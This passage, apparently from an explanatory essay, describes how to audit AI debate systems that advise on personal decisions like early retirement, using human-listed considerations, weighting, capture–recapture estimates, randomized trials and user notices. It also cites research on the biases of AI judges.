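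People outside the project then list the considerations that bear on each question. They work separately and see everything the user told the system, but not the debate. Each question needs more than one person. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed papers that two separate committees had reviewed for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and estimated that one reviewer raised only about 6% of the distinct issues that reviewers from the same pool would eventually have raised. A retirement offer has fewer aspects than a research paper, so each person should cover a larger share of them, but even a list from five people will have gaps.

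Someone also has to check the facts on the list. An AI model compared the reviewers' checkable criticisms with the papers and judged that the papers clearly contradicted 18% of them, although some authors may have fixed the problem after the review.

Next, people weight each consideration by importance, before they know which ones the debate raised. They need a written rule for this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had AI models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two models scored 0.18 without a written rule and another pair scored 0.66 with one, though part of that gain may come from using different models and details. For personal decisions, a builder might give 3 points to a consideration that could reverse some users' decision by itself, 2 to one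 that could change the terms or timing, and 1 to one that is only useful.

Weights can change the result considerably. In the early-retirement case, a debate that omits both the consulting clause and the paid leave has 80% coverage. If those two considerations count three times each, its coverage falls to 57% (8/14).

The matcher, a person or a model, then looks for each consideration in the transcript and either copies the passage that raises it or marks it absent. These two labels are enough. In the essay study by Kim, Chang and colleagues, the matching model agreed with the two researchers on only 63% and 69% of pairs when it chose among four labels, far less often than when it chose between match and no match. The builder should decide beforehand whether borderline passages, such as general advice to read the terms, count as raising a consideration.

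Coverage depends heavily on how finely people divide the list. Liu and colleagues sorted criticisms from past reviews into checklists of different lengths. On average, a paper's reviewers touched on 42% of the items in a list of 50 broad criticisms, but in the same reviews they touched on only 0.7% of the items in a list of 6,000 narrow ones. A builder can therefore compare two coverage figures only if both lists are equally detailed.

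The results should show which source raised each point. Suppose people list 200 considerations across 20 questions. Both advocates raise 70, only one advocate raises another 55, objections written by people add 20, and 55 are missing. Coverage is 72.5%, and it would be 62.5% without the human objections, so the builder can judge whether those objections are worth collecting. The margin of error on the 72.5% is at least 6 percentage points either way, and probably more, because considerations from the same question are not independent.

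The builder should repeat the audit whenever she changes a model, its instructions or its search tool. If she has added the missing considerations to the system, she needs new questions, because the old ones would make the system look better than it is.

### Why the arguing model should not compile or match the list

If a third copy of the model compiles the list, it will tend to omit the same points as the two advocates. With the invented miss rates from the early-retirement case, the debate would raise about 95% of the considerations on the copy's list but only 77% of those that matter.

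Having a model review a list someone else wrote does not solve this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models received answer keys and could remove wrong entries or add missing ones. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had planted, but restored only 10% to 15% of the valid entries the researchers had deleted.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing deleted text but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A list of considerations from people helps the matcher in a similar way, by telling it what to look for.

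Fox and colleagues, whose company uses AI judges in its evaluation service, found the same weakness in a more realistic task. They deleted a fact from a medical note and asked AI judges to score the note against a transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the judge scored the incomplete note below the complete one in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They scored notes with a false or altered statement below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs.

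Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the incomplete notes, while wrongly flagging 6% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else. In an audit, people supply the list, which makes the task easier, but a model could still accept a vague remark as a match. A person should therefore read the matched passage for every important consideration.

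The arguing model is an especially poor choice of matcher because it may be lenient with its own text. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check outputs against criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly mark it as passing if the judge had written the output. In the worst case, on programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error with its own output. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

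Deleting the model's name from the transcript is unlikely to help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Asking the same matcher many times is also unlikely to help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated ratings with a correlation of 0.9. A method that ignored this correlation underestimated the error rate by about 22 percentage points, whether each item had three ratings or 20.

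### Estimating what nobody has listed

The outside list is incomplete too, so a builder may want to know how many considerations both the advocates and the people missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, and they solve it with a method called capture–recapture. Suppose they catch, mark and release 100 deer, then later catch 50 and find that 25 have marks. Since half of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked deer are probably about half of the population, so there are about 200 deer in all.

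In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ items, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using capture-recapture for inspections in 1992. Each inspector searches a document for defects, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects remain.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad. One advocate raises 12 considerations and the other raises 10, with 8 in common, so together they find 14. People outside the project then list 9 considerations, 4 of which are among those 14.

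| Lists compared | Considerations on each | In common | Estimated total | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two advocates' | 12 and 10 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| The advocates' combined list and the people's | 14 and 9 | 4 | 31.5 | 19 |

Judging by the advocates alone, the estimated total is 15 considerations, and the debate covered 14 of them (93%). Adding the people's list raises the estimated total to 31.5 and lowers the debate's coverage to 44%, which is the share of the people's list that the advocates had raised (4 out of 9).

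The estimate from the two advocates was too low because the formula assumes that they search independently. When two copies of a model raise mostly the same points, the formula treats this as a sign that few points exist. The size of the error follows from the variance of the miss rate, m, as in the earlier calculation of shared misses. If N considerations matter, the estimate from two copies will be roughly

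N / (1 + Var(m) / (1 − mean m)²)

In the early-retirement case this gives 7.8 considerations instead of ten. The two copies find 7.7 on average, so the builder would conclude that they had missed almost nothing.

A margin of error does not reveal the problem. For small numbers, statisticians often use Chapman's version of the formula:

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 14.9 considerations for the two advocates, with a 95% interval from about 12.6 to 17.2. But the people's list brought the number found to 19. The interval allows for chance but not for a shared blind spot. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used the same formula to estimate how many markets two searches had missed, also warns that the estimate is too low when the searches tend to find the same items.

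Studies of software inspection have measured this bias by comparing estimates with known defect counts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from NASA software professionals who inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The inspectors worked separately, but some defects were harder to find than others. The simple formula's estimate was typically 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults when its assumptions did not hold.

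Briand and colleagues found no method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. For smaller teams, they tried multiplying each estimate by a correction from earlier documents, but some estimates stayed far too low and others became far too high. A builder probably can't correct an estimate from two advocates this way either.

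An estimate that includes people can be wrong in either direction. If people are good at thinking of exactly what models miss, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. Because the lists are so short, one matching error can also change the estimate a lot. If the matcher had overlooked one of the four shared considerations, the estimate would have been 42 instead of 31.5.

The estimate excludes considerations that nobody in either group would raise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own capture–recapture estimate of how many useful prompt fragments its searches had not yet found. That estimate covers what the same searches would find if they continued, not what a different kind of search might find.

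The method is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep searching than for producing a figure to publish. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) used a simulation to test how well it guided that decision. Chapman's formula did best, and following it led to better decisions than never reinspecting a document. A high estimate from AI advocates is a good reason to ask more people, but a low estimate doesn't justify ending the search if both advocates are copies of one model.

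### Testing whether an omission changes decisions

An audit can show that debates omit a consideration, but not whether hearing it would change anyone's decision. To test that, a builder can give many people the same question and debate, and add the missing consideration to the transcript for a randomly chosen half of them. The other half should get a passage of the same length that repeats something already in the debate, so that the extra text alone doesn't explain any difference. For the consulting clause, the builder would compare how many people in each group would accept the offer as it stands.

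The number of people she needs in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that she expects to make a given choice. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people per group. A change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560.

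One missing consideration may well have a small effect. The large shifts in the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues came from leaving out all three of one side's arguments, and leaving out one would usually cause a smaller shift.

The average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose one user in five plans to work as a consultant, and learning about the clause raises their rate of refusing the offer from 50% to 80%. The refusal rate across all users rises by only 6 percentage points, and the builder would need about 1,080 people per group to detect this. If she recruits only people who plan to consult, she needs about 36 per group. She should work out in advance whom a consideration affects. This also helps when a consideration leads some people to accept and others to refuse, because the two shifts can cancel out in the average.

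A change in decisions does not prove that they improved, so the result is most useful for considerations that people have already judged important. The builder should use past or hypothetical decisions, since it would be wrong to withhold an important point from someone about to sign an agreement.

### What to tell the user

The user can't see from the transcript who wrote each side or what nobody checked, so the system has to tell her. For the woman with the early-retirement offer, a notice might read:

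> One AI model wrote both sides of this debate, so both sides may have missed the same things. An employment lawyer and two former employees wrote the objections labeled with their job titles. Nobody has read your agreement or checked your pension figures. Before you decide, it could help to ask someone who took a similar offer what surprised them.

If the advocates come from two providers, the builder should state this in the notice without suggesting that the advocates are independent. The notice can include a coverage figure from the latest audit, such as "in debates about leaving a job, the advocates raised 62% of the important points that people listed". The builder should label this as an average over past questions, because the user may otherwise take it as a score for her own debate.

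The debate trials by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did not compare debates with and without a notice, so they don't show whether a notice would change how much people rely on the advocates. The group studies by Lee and colleagues and Nemeth and colleagues suggest that an objection can have less effect when an AI delivers it or when people know it was assigned. A notice could therefore lead a user to dismiss a good objection along with the bad ones.

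The readers in the school experiment felt well informed but were open to reading more, so a notice that suggests a specific next step seems more promising than one that says only that AI can make mistakes.

A builder can test a notice by randomly assigning people to four groups, which differ in whether people see the notice and whether the debate includes an important consideration. A good notice would make people more cautious mainly when the consideration is missing. If it makes them equally cautious about a complete debate, it has only lowered their trust in general. This test needs more people than the simpler test, with about 770 in each group to detect a 10-point difference between the notice's effects on complete and incomplete debates.

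### Warning signs in a single debate

Few users will ever see an audit, but a user or builder can look for signs of trouble in one transcript.

| Sign | In the early-retirement case | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept a premise that nobody has checked | Both assume that she will stop working | Ask the user whether it is true |
| No point depends on the user's circumstances | The same debate would suit any 58-year-old | Change one fact about her and run the debate again |
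| Both sides recommend the same compromise | Both advise her to accept after "careful planning" | Ask people who made each choice what they would add |
| The advice names no specific risk | One side tells her to read the terms, but not what to look for | Ask for the clause or figure that could change the decision |
| Both sides rely on the same source | Both cite one pension guide | Have each advocate search separately |
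| Later rounds add no new points | The advocates keep returning to the size of the lump sum | Stop the debate and ask for considerations that neither side has raised |

A sign of this kind justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that anything is missing. Both sides may accept a premise because it is true, or cite the same pension guide because it is the best one. A debate with none of these signs may still be incomplete, since two advocates can discuss her mortgage and savings in detail and never ask who looks after her father.
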